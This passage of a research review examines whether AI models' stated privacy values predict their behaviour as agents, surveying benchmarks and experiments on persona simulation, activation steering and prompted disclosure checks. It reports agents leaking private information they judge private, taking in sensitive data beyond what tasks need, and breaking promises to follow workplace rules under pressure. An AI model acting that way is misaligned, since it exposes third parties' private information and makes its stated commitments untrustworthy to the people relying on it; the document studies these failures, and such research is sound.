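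The average ratings also show little conflict between the models' concern for privacy and their willingness to give it up. Average concern was above 5 for every model, while average acceptance was below the midpoint of 4, ranging from 2.49 to 3.81. If the models have a privacy paradox, it appears only when they have information to send.

### Privacy as one of sixteen values

A ranking makes a model choose between values, instead of letting it agree with every statement as a questionnaire can. But the LitmusValues test by Chiu and colleagues suggests that stated rankings are no better at predicting a model's choices. Privacy came 14th of 16 values when they asked two models directly, but first in the models' choices on dilemmas. Across all 16 values, the rank correlation between the two lists was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither is significant, because with only 16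 values a correlation must be beyond about 0.5 in either direction. The stated rankings therefore didn't reliably predict the models' choices, either directly or in reverse.

The ranking from Claude's choices was more stable than the ranking it gave when asked directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings from choices scored 0.76 across different kinds of dilemma, and the stated rankings scored 0.55 across different wordings of the question.

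Privacy's first-place ranking is less certain. Chiu and colleagues rated values the way chess players are rated, from the results of matches between them. When a model picked an action, every value supporting that action was counted as beating every value supporting the alternative. A value can therefore rise because it often appears beside others that the model favours. Their definition of privacy also includes "maintaining appropriate boundaries", which covers a good deal besides personal information. The dilemmas came from questions about the risks of advanced AI, where respecting privacy may often be the same thing as not overstepping.

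A model that ranks privacy highly won't necessarily keep a secret. Every leading model that Chiu and colleagues tested ranked privacy first or second, so the ranking barely distinguishes them. Yet they split on a dilemma in which an AI writing teacher, whose instructions cover only technical marking, finds signs of trouble at home in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported the signs to human overseers, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

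The models differed in how they ranked a competing value, care for others. It was in the top three for Gemini and DeepSeek and 10th or 11th for the other two. Across the dilemmas, too, actions supported by care were about twice as likely as other actions to involve a privacy violation, and the rate was nearly as high for actions supported by protection from harm. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigned both the values and the violations, so part of this link may reflect how it describes such actions. But the link fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that a privacy value can't be read in isolation. How much an agent values helping might predict whether it will pass on a troubling secret better than how much it values privacy.

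Chiu and colleagues also compared models' choices in the dilemmas with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse to help with things such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Across 28 models, those whose choices favoured privacy tended to score better (a rank correlation of 0.51). This suggests that the ranking reflects something general, perhaps caution, but HarmBench doesn't test what an agent discloses in an ordinary email.

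### Letting a model decline to rank

In the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, models' stated rankings matched their forced choices much better once the models could answer "depends" or "equal". The stated rankings then rested only on comparisons in which a model chose one value over the other. This may have improved the match because a question like "Which is more important, privacy or care?" is hard to answer in general if the answer depends on who would learn what.

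The models used these options to decline at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some declined nearly all of them. Much of the apparent conflict between the models' stated values and their choices had come from comparisons in which they had no firm preference. When models could decline, the more capable ones tended to show better agreement between values and choices (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). This pattern was absent when they had to choose.

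Despite the improvement, a ranking built from the remaining answers may rest on few comparisons. If a model answers "depends" whenever privacy is weighed against any value except creativity, privacy's place in the ranking comes from that one comparison. The agreement vanished when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, because so many choices dropped out that few were left to compare. Its disappearance doesn't show that the models' choices departed from their stated values.

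The correlation of about 0.7 that one Llama model reached is also weak evidence about privacy. If a model ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in its choices, and put the other 15 values in the same order both times, the correlation would still be 0.73. Mahajan and colleagues don't report a separate result for privacy, so we can't tell from their study whether the mismatch that Chiu and colleagues found for privacy shrank, grew or stayed the same.

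They also put a model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions and told it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This should have helped if models just failed to think of their values when choosing. A few small models improved, but many got worse, including every Claude model tested. However, a list of 16 ranked values is a clumsy reminder, and a short question about one private fact might work better.

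### Studies that leave privacy out

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with their choices on a larger scale. The researchers placed each of 56 values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. Seven models were first asked how far they agreed with the value, then asked to choose between two written actions, one expressing it and one rejecting it.

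The models' answers about their values conflicted with their choices in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, a much harsher measure. As they calculate it, F1 counts agreement only on the values a model rejects, and models reject few. No model averaged above about 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18 even though its answers and choices matched in 81% of cases. In nearly all its mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value such as wealth or social power, then picked the action that expressed it.

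This is decent evidence that stated values usually match choices between written actions, with regular exceptions. But it barely covers privacy, which is not among the 56 values. One of the researchers sorted the mismatches by the harm they might cause and labelled four of roughly 7,100 as "privacy invasion". That count is uncertain because the appendix appears to swap the definitions of privacy invasion and psychological harm. An evaluator therefore can't cite the 14% to 19% as the rate at which models' choices contradict their stated privacy values.

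How well a model's stated preferences predict its behaviour may depend on the task. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured which entities five leading models preferred, then tested whether the models treated those entities differently without being told to act on their preferences. All five favoured their preferred entities when giving donation advice, and refused more often to recommend donations to the others. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one was less accurate and two showed no difference. The study found no evidence of an effect on complex agent tasks.

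Slama and colleagues found that models' stated preferences predicted their advice but not how well they performed as agents. Performance may not reveal preferences, since someone can do equally good work for a client they dislike. Deciding whether to include a diagnosis in an email may be more like giving advice, so stated values could still predict it. A researcher could adapt the study's design to privacy by asking a model which of twenty kinds of information are most private, then testing whether the same model, as an agent, protects those kinds best. Testing within one model avoids comparing a handful of models that all give similar answers.

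*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model placed high weight on environmental outcomes in standard preference tests, but that the models' choices in strategic games implied much lower weights. The models also appeared more generous to their partners in the tests than in the games. This resembles a level gap for both generosity and the environment, but these results don't show whether the models with the highest stated weights were also the most generous in the games.

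### Promises that every model makes

If every model makes the same promise, that promise can't help anyone choose between them, even if it is sincere and relevant. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show this ceiling effect in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They tested three recent models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on workplace rules in 12 regulated fields. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then they described a case, adding a deadline or an insistent manager in some versions, gave the model a choice of actions, and challenged its decision.

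Another model scored each opening promise from 1 to 5. In all 5,760 runs the promise scored at least 4, which counted as a strong commitment.

| Model | Average promise (out of 5) | Followed the rule after the challenge | Promised but broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Kang and colleagues point out that the last column is the failure rate, since every run began with a promise. Someone who checked only whether a model promised to follow the rules would have passed all three models and missed the difference between Gemma and GLM. At that threshold, the promises varied too little to predict anything.

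The averages rank the three models in the same order as their conduct does. Stated values could therefore still weakly predict conduct near the top of the scale, but the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and a difference of 0.08 points would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

These were general promises to follow policy, made before the model knew the case, and the model then chose what to do from a list. The study gives no separate figure for privacy rules. Its failure rates are far below those in AgentTell, whose agents broke more than half of their promises of secrecy. That is some reason to think a promise is easier to keep when the options are spelled out than when a breach looks like an ordinary click. Kang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to recall the specific policy might produce more varied answers, but they didn't test this.

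## Whether models given a person's privacy attitudes behave as that person does

When models' stated privacy values are nearly the same, they are little help in predicting what each model will disclose. Researchers can instead have a model role-play someone who is very worried about privacy or someone who is unconcerned, and see whether its choices change. If the person is a real survey respondent, researchers can also compare the model's answers with that person's.

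### Predicting real people's answers

James Flemings and Murali Annavaram built *PrivacySIM* from five published surveys about privacy and AI. They took 200 respondents from each survey and asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict how each person had answered seven or ten questions.

The models received different combinations of three kinds of detail about the person: demographics, such as age and education; experience, meaning how the person used AI tools; and attitudes, such as general privacy concern and trust. Demographics were available in only three of the surveys. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's answer exactly or, on the one scale that ran from 0 to 100, came within 15 points.

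The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was right when given a person's experience and attitudes. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer to each question.

| Survey | What the model had to predict | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbots | Who may see health details from a consultation | 29.3% | 42.5% |
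| ChatGPT conversations | Whether sharing them would be appropriate | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| AI agent permissions | What an imaginary assistant may share with apps | 42.7% | 54.0% |
| Chatbots in group chats | Whether their access to data would cause concern or change behaviour | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Everyday chatbot use | How often the person had shared ten kinds of information | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Gemini averaged 40.4%, while always choosing the most common answer averaged 48.8% despite using no information about the individual. The comparison puts Gemini at a disadvantage, because finding the most common answer requires the survey results, including the answers to be predicted. But it suggests that many of the model's errors came from mispredicting how people in general would answer.

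Personal details improved the models' accuracy slightly. Across eight of the models, average accuracy rose from 35.3% with no details to 38.6% with experience and attitudes. On the three surveys with demographics, it rose from 36.0% to 40.7% when the models had demographics, experience and attitudes. Demographics alone made almost no difference.

Flemings and Annavaram report that attitudes alone often predicted people's answers less well than experience alone, and that the two together worked best. They attribute the weaker result for attitudes to the privacy paradox. For two of the models, their exact averages show that the difference was small.

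| Details supplied | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Attitudes | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| Experience | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| Both | 40.3% | 39.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash did 0.7 percentage points better when given a person's experience than when given their attitudes, while Gemma did slightly worse. Differences this small are weak evidence for a paradox.

The categories also overlap. In the health survey, "experience" includes whether people gave the chatbot personal information and why. One respondent said they hadn't because of privacy concerns, so that answer contains both a past disclosure decision and a privacy attitude. In the group-chat survey, "attitudes" means beliefs about what data a chatbot can see, and one of the answers the model has to predict is whether such access would raise privacy concerns, rather than whether the person would disclose something.

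Only the survey of everyday chatbot use in *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) asked people how often they had actually shared information, and it relied on their own reports. Zufferey and colleagues warn that "never shared" may only mean that the person never needed to. For example, many people had never told a chatbot about their religion, but most weren't worried about doing so.

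The survey by Zufferey and colleagues did find one pattern that looks like the paradox. Some people ran a chatbot on their own computer as well as using online services, and half of them gave privacy as a reason. Yet this group shared more with the online services than people who used only those services. Zufferey and colleagues mention the paradox as a possible explanation, but note that privacy was one of the answers listed on the questionnaire. The group also used the online services more often and for more purposes, so they may have had more reasons to share.

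### Past decisions as a guide to new ones

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between attitudes and past behaviour. One model summarised a real respondent's answers as a short persona, a description of someone for a model to play. A second model then used the persona to predict the respondent's other answers. In a survey about smart speakers, personas built from people's sharing decisions predicted further decisions with 87% accuracy, compared with 67% for personas built from attitudes. In a survey about biometric data, the figures were 63% and 50%.

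Fawaz and colleagues suggest that the privacy paradox may explain this, though they note that all their data come from surveys. The measurement account is a simpler explanation. Each person in the smart-speaker survey answered about 144 questions with the same structure, such as whether a given skill could receive their sleeping hours. Because the questions are so similar, a person's answers to most of them predict the rest well. The attitude questions were more general, so answers to them would predict less well even if nobody contradicted themselves.

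Personas built from Americans' 2014 attitudes did, however, reproduce the overall distribution of behaviour answers in 2023 better than personas built from their 2014 behaviour, scoring 0.81 against 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This may be because habits tied to particular technologies go out of date faster than attitudes. The result is about populations, so it doesn't show that a person's attitudes predict what that person will do years later.

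### Repeating human experiments with simulated people

Li and colleagues tested whether groups of simulated people produce the same overall results as human participants. Their benchmark has four tests of attitudes, 11 of behaviour and 15 of "coherence", which covers relationships such as whether more concerned people perceive more risk. The simulated participants received demographic details, and some also received a written persona.

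The attitude score compares average questionnaire answers:

attitude score = 100 × (1 − |d| / 2)

Here d is the difference between the simulated and human averages, in standard deviations. The lowest possible score is 0, and a difference of half a standard deviation scores 75.

For behaviour, they divide how often simulated people do something in one condition by how often they do it in another. The ratio, r, should be above 1 if the effect goes in the same direction as in the human study:

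behaviour score = 50r, if r is at most 1
behaviour score = 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100, if r is above 1 (with r capped at 100)

A simulation with no effect therefore scores 50. Li and colleagues describe 100 as perfect alignment, but the formula doesn't include the size of the human effect. In the gift-card experiment, the human ratio was about 5.4. A simulation that matched this ratio would score 68, while one that exaggerated it to 20 would score 83.

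Behaviour scores averaged 56.1, with a median of 51.5. The median corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, so in at least half of the results the effect was very small, absent or in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues don't give scores for each of the 11 experiments, so readers can't tell which ones the models reproduced. The clearest success they describe is a test of whether people give real details on a sign-up page. With personas tailored to the scenario, all 100 simulated users gave false or partial details when the page had no link to a privacy policy, but only 21 did when it had one. With personas describing general attitudes to privacy and security, nearly all the simulated users gave false details with or without the link.

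Changing only the persona could also reverse the result. In a test of whether people reveal more on a casual web page than on a professional one, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 when given demographic details and 1 when given tailored personas. By the formula, the simulated people with demographic details disclosed about 11 times as often on the casual page as on the professional one, while those with tailored personas disclosed about a fiftieth as often.

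Some models also reversed the finding that more control over publication leads people to disclose more. However, the paper inverts the ratio for this test, defining it as disclosure with low control divided by disclosure with high control. If the researchers calculated it that way, a model that behaved like the human participants would have scored below 50. The paper gives no separate result for the gift-card test.

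Another problem with tailored personas is that they can include the behavior being tested. One example describes a man who quickly accepts app permissions when an app seems useful, even if the request feels excessive. If a model given this persona accepts a permission, it is following a choice already determined by another prompt.

GPT-4.1 Nano had the best attitude score, at 78.6, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best behaviour score, at 67.1. The next-best behaviour score was nearly eight points lower, so GPT-4.1 Nano scored at most about 59 on behaviour. Gemini's 67.1 is hard to interpret because a model that matched people exactly may score below 70.

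Changes that improved either the attitude score or the behaviour score often lowered the other. Tailored personas did best on behaviour but scored 17 points below the general privacy personas on attitudes. Telling models to weigh convenience, effort and risk raised behaviour scores by about three points and lowered attitude scores by about two. In one case, a simulated person's motivation to take every security step dropped from 5 out of 5 ("extremely motivated") to 3. Real people often give idealistic answers on a questionnaire and then act more practically, and a single prompt didn't reproduce both the answers and the behaviour.

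A model could match people's average attitudes and average behaviour without reproducing the relation between the two. The benchmark doesn't test whether the simulated people who express more concern disclose less. Its closest test links concern to trust, perceived risk and the intention to disclose, and GPT-5 scored 96.7 on it with the prompt about trade-offs. But that test doesn't cover actual disclosure, and the human evidence for a paradox is often a gap between what people intend to disclose and what they do disclose.

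### Learned inconsistency or weak evidence?

These results could mean that models have learned the privacy paradox from text about people. Their training data presumably include many accounts of people who complain about surveillance but share their details anyway, so a model playing a worried person might disclose freely too.

The accuracy figures don't support this reading. If worried people do disclose freely and a model had learned which ones do, being given their attitudes shouldn't mislead it. Flemings and Annavaram also tried a prompt that named the privacy paradox and told models that attitudes and behaviour can differ. When the models were given only attitudes, this prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 0.9 points and left Gemma's almost unchanged. Telling models that some people are inconsistent evidently doesn't help them much to identify those people.

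Models may portray people as more consistent than they are. The simulated users with general privacy personas distrusted the sign-up page whether or not it had a privacy policy. Outside privacy, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated.

Even when privacy isn't involved, role-playing models can act differently from how they describe themselves. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models told only "You are a student" reported moderate signs of ADHD, but observers saw weak signs in their behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) similarly found that models' reports about their personas were stronger and steadier than observers' ratings. A gap between a simulated person's stated privacy attitudes and behaviour could therefore come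 from role-play in general.

The other reading is that attitudes are weak evidence about anyone's behaviour, whether a person or a model makes the prediction. This fits the human research better. Suppose concern and disclosure have a correlation of −0.1, both follow bell curves, and people's answers are spread evenly over five options. Someone who knew nothing about a person would guess correctly 20% of the time, and knowing the person's level of concern could raise this to only about 22%. Knowing people's attitudes improved accuracy by 1.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.2 for Gemma. The surveys don't meet these assumptions exactly, but a weak relation would produce gains of this size.

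Some of the weakness may still come from the models. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on more than 70,000 answers to a general survey of values. Detailed personas did not clearly improve the predictions overall and often made them worse. In PrivacySIM, persona details helped much more with some people than with others. They raised the accuracy of four leading models from 33.9% to 42.4% for highly concerned people with moderate AI experience, but only from 35.4% to 36.5% for less concerned people with a lot of AI experience. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models wrongly assume heavy AI users are happy to share their data.

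A more direct test would change only the persona's level of privacy concern and measure how much the model's choices change. That change could then be compared with the difference in choices between real people at the same two levels of concern. A larger change in the model would mean it exaggerates how consistently people act on their concerns, while a similar change would mean it has learned the human relation between concern and behavior. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, because a model can be wrong by following an attitude too closely or by ignoring it.

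### Playing a person and acting as an agent

In these studies, models predict how another person would answer, so the results don't show what a model discloses when it acts as itself. Li and colleagues told their models to answer as the person would, "not as an AI", and PrivacySIM asked for the answers of a specific participant. A model could be more or less careful with information than the person it imitates. For example, a model that leaks its users' secrets could still correctly predict that a cautious person would refuse to share a bank password.

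Removing the personal details doesn't reveal a model's own values either. In one PrivacySIM example, GPT-5.4 received no personal details, and the summary of its reasoning shows it decided to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". The simulated people also chose from set answers, mostly about their own information, rather than writing messages about others.

One purpose Fawaz and colleagues have in mind for predictions about people is to help an assistant decide what to share for its user. At 67% accuracy, the assistant would misjudge about one in three of the smart-speaker decisions. Even if it correctly predicted that the user would withhold something, it might still share it, since agents often disclose what the same model calls private.

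## Why agents disclose information they recognise as private

An agent that tells eight people about Maria's chemotherapy could have gone wrong in four ways. The model may not know that the team should not be told about a colleague's treatment (ignorance). It may know this but not apply it while rescheduling the meeting (neglect). It may apply the norm to what it writes but miss that another act, such as opening a page or attaching a file, reveals the treatment (unseen disclosure). Or it may recognise the breach and commit it anyway because that helps finish the task (trade-off). "Know" here means only that the model answers correctly when asked.

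| Explanation | Answer to a matched judgement question | What should reduce leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong | Stating the norm |
| Neglect | Right | Making the agent judge each disclosure before it acts |
| Unseen disclosure | Right about the fact, wrong about what the act reveals | Explaining who can see the act |
| Trade-off | Right | Removing the conflict or the pressure to finish |

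An agent's written reasoning can also help distinguish neglect from a trade-off. We would expect an agent that weighed privacy against another goal and disclosed the information anyway to mention privacy in its reasoning, and one that neglected privacy not to mention it. This evidence is imperfect because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its action.

PrivacyLens suggests that ignorance is not the main reason strong models leak private information, since GPT-4 leaked far more often than it misjudged a case when questioned. But a correct answer to a question shows little about what happens inside a model while it carries out a task, so some researchers have studied models' internal activity.

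### Norms that a classifier can read

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, by Haoran Wang, Li Xiong and Kai Shu, tested whether these numbers contain privacy norms. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. Each scenario ended in an unfinished sentence that called for a privacy verdict, and the researchers recorded the activations at that point. They then trained a simple classifier:

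P(appropriate) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training sets only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

In all four models, the classifier separated proper from improper disclosures perfectly at the best layer. Some of this success may come from wording, since the mention of a dinner party already suggests that a disclosure is improper. But a classifier trained on these pairs also transferred to scenarios from ConfAIde, where at best it ranked a proper disclosure above an improper one 84% of the time.

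The researchers then tested one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, in 200 role-plays. In one, the model plays Cameron. Alex has told Cameron in confidence about an eating disorder, and a colleague asks over lunch why Alex has been away so much. The model disclosed private information in 85 role-plays (42.5%). Sharing was appropriate in 100 of the 200 role-plays. The paper doesn't specify how many of the leaks occurred in the other 100, but if all of them did, the model leaked private information in 85% of the role-plays where sharing was inappropriate.

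Wang, Xiong and Shu's classifier read the model's activations while it was processing a request for a privacy verdict, not while it was answering as Cameron. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models have the norm but fail to act on it. The model may not have represented the norm during the role-play, or it may have represented it without any effect on its answer. Running the classifier during the role-play would help to distinguish these possibilities.

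Even if a classifier found the privacy norm in the model's activations at that moment, that wouldn't show that the model used it. A classifier picks up any pattern that predicts the right label, and that pattern may have no effect on the later layers that produce the next word.

A better test is to change the pattern and see whether behaviour changes. For information type, recipient and transmission principle, the researchers found the direction in which activations shift when that parameter changes. They then added all three directions while the model was writing:

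h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

The number α sets the strength of the push. With α at 1, leakage fell from 42.5% to 5%, according to the paper's introduction and main results table. Other parts of the paper give the final leakage as 0.5%, which matches the reported reduction of 98.8%.

The fall in disclosure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has become incoherent will also disclose less. At the same strength, the model's helpfulness on 200 ordinary instructions fell from 4.58 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its coherence also fell to the minimum. The damage may have been smaller in the role-play tests, where the automatic evaluator rated 90% of the adjusted answers as appropriate. But on ConfAIde, pushing along any one of the three directions at half strength raised leakage from 24.1% to more than 50%, and only the combination lowered it, which is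 odd if each direction represents part of a norm.

All four models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and much older than the models behind current agents. The study is decent evidence that a model can contain the information it needs to judge a disclosure, but it doesn't establish why the model discloses.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation between readable and usable information in a simpler setting, where the model gpt-oss-20b had to find a key and open a door on a small grid. The researchers could predict from the model's activations how settled it was on its next move. But adding the activation pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern.

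Editing the written reasoning worked much better than editing the activations. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, adding a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct changed its preferred move every time. At 95% or above, the added sentence changed the move in 62.5% of cases. The experiment tested only one model, on a task with no private information, and other edits to the activations might have worked. But if written reasoning influences an agent's choices this much, a privacy judgement may need to appear there to affect what the agent sends.

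### Making the agent judge each disclosure first

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, tested this idea on the PrivacyLens cases. When they first used a general prompt telling the agent to respect privacy, a model that classified private information correctly 98.0% of the time still leaked in 33.1% of cases. The reasoning in the leaking cases rarely mentioned privacy, which is what we would expect if neglect caused the leaks. One agent wrote, "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now".

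Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a longer prompt that adds two steps before the final message. The agent first lists every flow of information the message would create, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then judges whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and leaves out any it rejects. The basic version supplies no list of norms, so the agent relies on judgements the model can already make.

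| Model | Leaked with a general privacy prompt | Leaked with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 37.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 39.8% | 24.2% |

The agents remained useful. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell only from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

Two variations help to explain the improvement. When the agent had to judge the flows without writing down its verdicts, Qwen3-14B's leakage rose back from 15.9% to 30.6%, although GPT-4o's rose only to 11.4%. Adding a guideline based on American privacy law, which should help a model that doesn't know the norms, lowered GPT-4o's leakage by one percentage point and didn't lower Qwen3-14B's. Not knowing the norms therefore seems to be a minor cause of leakage in these models.

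DeepSeek-R1 leaked in about 178 cases without the check and in 36 with it. In 18 of those 36, it misjudged the disclosure, and in 11 it judged correctly but included the information anyway. It missed the information flow altogether in three, and the other four reflected problems with the automatic evaluator. If the 18 misjudged cases were also among the original leaks, misjudgement explains only about a tenth of those leaks.

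Neglect is the simplest explanation for most of the rest, but PrivacyChecker can't prove it because the prompt also tells the agent to act on its own verdicts, which could give privacy more weight in a trade-off. In 11 cases, the agent ignored its own verdict, so including a judgement in its reasoning isn't always enough to change what it does.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with newer models and longer sequences of work. Its benchmark has 5,873 tasks in sequences of four to eight, with new mail, notes and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Before acting, a PrivacyFlow agent traces where each piece of information came from, records what each recipient already knows, and works out what that recipient could infer from the message. It then carries out a reduced plan, blocks the action or consults the user.

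This planning, which makes an agent work through each disclosure, cut the number of steps with a leak by 53% to 80% across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A plain instruction to preserve privacy, tested on three of them, changed the share of leak-free steps by at most 3.2 percentage points. With that instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 13.7% of steps, up from 10.5%.

The planning also lowered average task scores, from 0.90 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V3.2 but only from 0.97 to 0.94 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of Gemini's new failures came from incomplete actions, such as messages that omitted details the task needed, rather than refusals.

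Staab and colleagues also classified 200 of the leaks that remained in Gemini's runs. In about half, the agent chose more detail than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a ZIP code. In another 62, it underrated how sensitive something was or overestimated consent. In one of these, it took a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula. These 62 leaks are the closest to ignorance, and they suggest that ignorance matters more in hard cases than in the fairly obvious ones in PrivacyLens.

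### Disclosures that don't look like disclosures

Another 23 of those leaks involved facts that seemed vague but were revealing to a particular reader. "Medical hardship" tells most people little, but a hospital that is owed money can compare it with the patient's records. An agent could know that the diagnosis is private and still not realise that this phrase reveals it.

Clicks raise the same problem, as the broken promises in AgentTell showed. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied clicks on live shopping sites. Each agent received a request mixed with personal details it didn't need. For example, someone who wants glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or clicking a filter for divorce party supplies. It could also imply the divorce by searching for products for single mothers.

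Roh and colleagues ran 180 tasks with two frameworks and three models. They report that the agents' behaviour revealed five times as much as the text they typed. That ratio comes from explicit disclosures on Amazon by GPT-4o in the Browser-Use framework. The table also includes implied disclosures and the same agent's results on eBay.

| Kind of disclosure | Amazon, text | Amazon, behaviour | eBay, text | eBay, behaviour |
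|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 182 | 905 | 58 | 28 |
| Implied | 325 | 45 | 62 | 58 |
| Total | 507 | 950 | 120 | 86 |

Overall, behaviour revealed more than text on Amazon, though less than twice as much, and text revealed more on eBay. In the other framework, AutoGen, clicks and scrolling accounted for most explicit disclosures on both sites.

These counts are good evidence that a filter on typed text would miss many disclosures, but weaker evidence that agents don't realise what a click reveals. An agent that clicks more often than it types will disclose more by clicking even if it is equally careful with both, so a fair comparison needs the share of clicks and the share of typed entries that reveal something. Some of the unneeded details, such as a preference for Bluetooth, were also harmless, so an agent had little reason to hide them.

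The image leaks that Wang and Zhang recorded are more consistent with agents not noticing what they disclose, because agents often attached a revealing picture without describing it and leaked sensitive text much less often. But agents can also be careless with text they enter themselves. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a September 2025 test in which Perplexity's Comet browser copied a user's conversation history directly into another site's search box.

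One direct test is to ask the model what the site's owner could learn from a particular click. In separate runs, the researcher would tell the agent that the owner logs every click. If this alone reduced leakage, the agent probably hadn't realised that its clicks disclosed information.

Agents with memory can build up personal information about a user even when no single message looks like a breach. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, based on American census records, who each had 80 sessions with a support agent. Only some agents could consult summaries of earlier sessions. With memory, 38.1% of the agent's responses brought up a personal detail from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. Users mostly let such details pass uncorrected, but they also confirmed them more often than users whose agent had no memory. After the opening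 message, 18.5% of user messages stated a personal fact outright, compared with 12.1% without memory. Whether the user had confirmed a detail or let it pass, the next summary could record it and the agent could bring it up again.

To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed the agent's mentions of some attributes for ten sessions. Users explicitly disclosed 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions were left in. This reduction was about 2.3 times as large as expected from the effect on the user's next message alone.

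Here, when the agent repeats what users have told it, they disclose more. The study doesn't show that an agent that leaks once to an outsider will leak more later. Its main results come from simulated users, although a pilot with eight people found an effect in the same direction. Checking each message separately can still miss this loop, because repeating to users what they have already told the agent seems to break no norm, yet their replies can make the stored record more revealing to anyone who obtains it.

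Kaneko and colleagues also told the agent not to state, presuppose or ask users to confirm personal attributes unless the users had raised them. An outsider could then infer only about as much from the record as when the agent had no memory, and helpfulness didn't change. The instruction may have worked so much better than a general appeal to privacy because it specified what to avoid.

### Is disclosure the price of finishing the task?

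More capable agents sometimes expose more private information, which could mean that they give up privacy to complete tasks. The main evidence comes from *PrivacyPeek*, which measures what information agents acquire, a step before disclosure. In one case, an agent needs two laboratory results and can request either only those fields or the whole patient record, which includes a national identity number and a home address.

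Ten agents attempted 1,182 such cases. Llama-3.2-3B took in sensitive information it didn't need in 6.8% of cases, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 52.0%, the highest. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take in more of this information (rank correlation 0.82). After each task, the researchers asked a question designed to draw out a sensitive fact, and the agents revealed it in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases.

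The correlation depends heavily on the weaker agents, which completed fewer tasks and took in less unneeded information. Among the five agents that completed the most tasks, it is only 0.30. GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of tasks, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4, but took in unneeded information in only 20.6% of cases. For every agent, the rate in completed cases was at most about three percentage points above its overall rate, so taking in extra data had little to do with success. Every task could also be completed without the extra data. Capable agents seem to be better at reaching data, and some of them are less selective about what they take in.

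The tasks in PrivacyFlow's benchmark didn't require a breach either. Staab and colleagues emphasise that 85.6% to 92.3% of leaks happened on steps where the agent achieved its goal, but this is weak evidence that leaking helped. The agents succeeded on most steps, with average scores of 0.85 to 0.97, so roughly the same share of leaks would fall on successful steps by chance.

In SPILLage, private details seem to have made the agents' tasks harder. When Roh and colleagues removed the unneeded details from the requests, the success rate of Browser-Use agents rose by about eight percentage points on average, although it fell slightly in one of the six comparisons. Browser-Use agents report their own success, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests that they needed the details.

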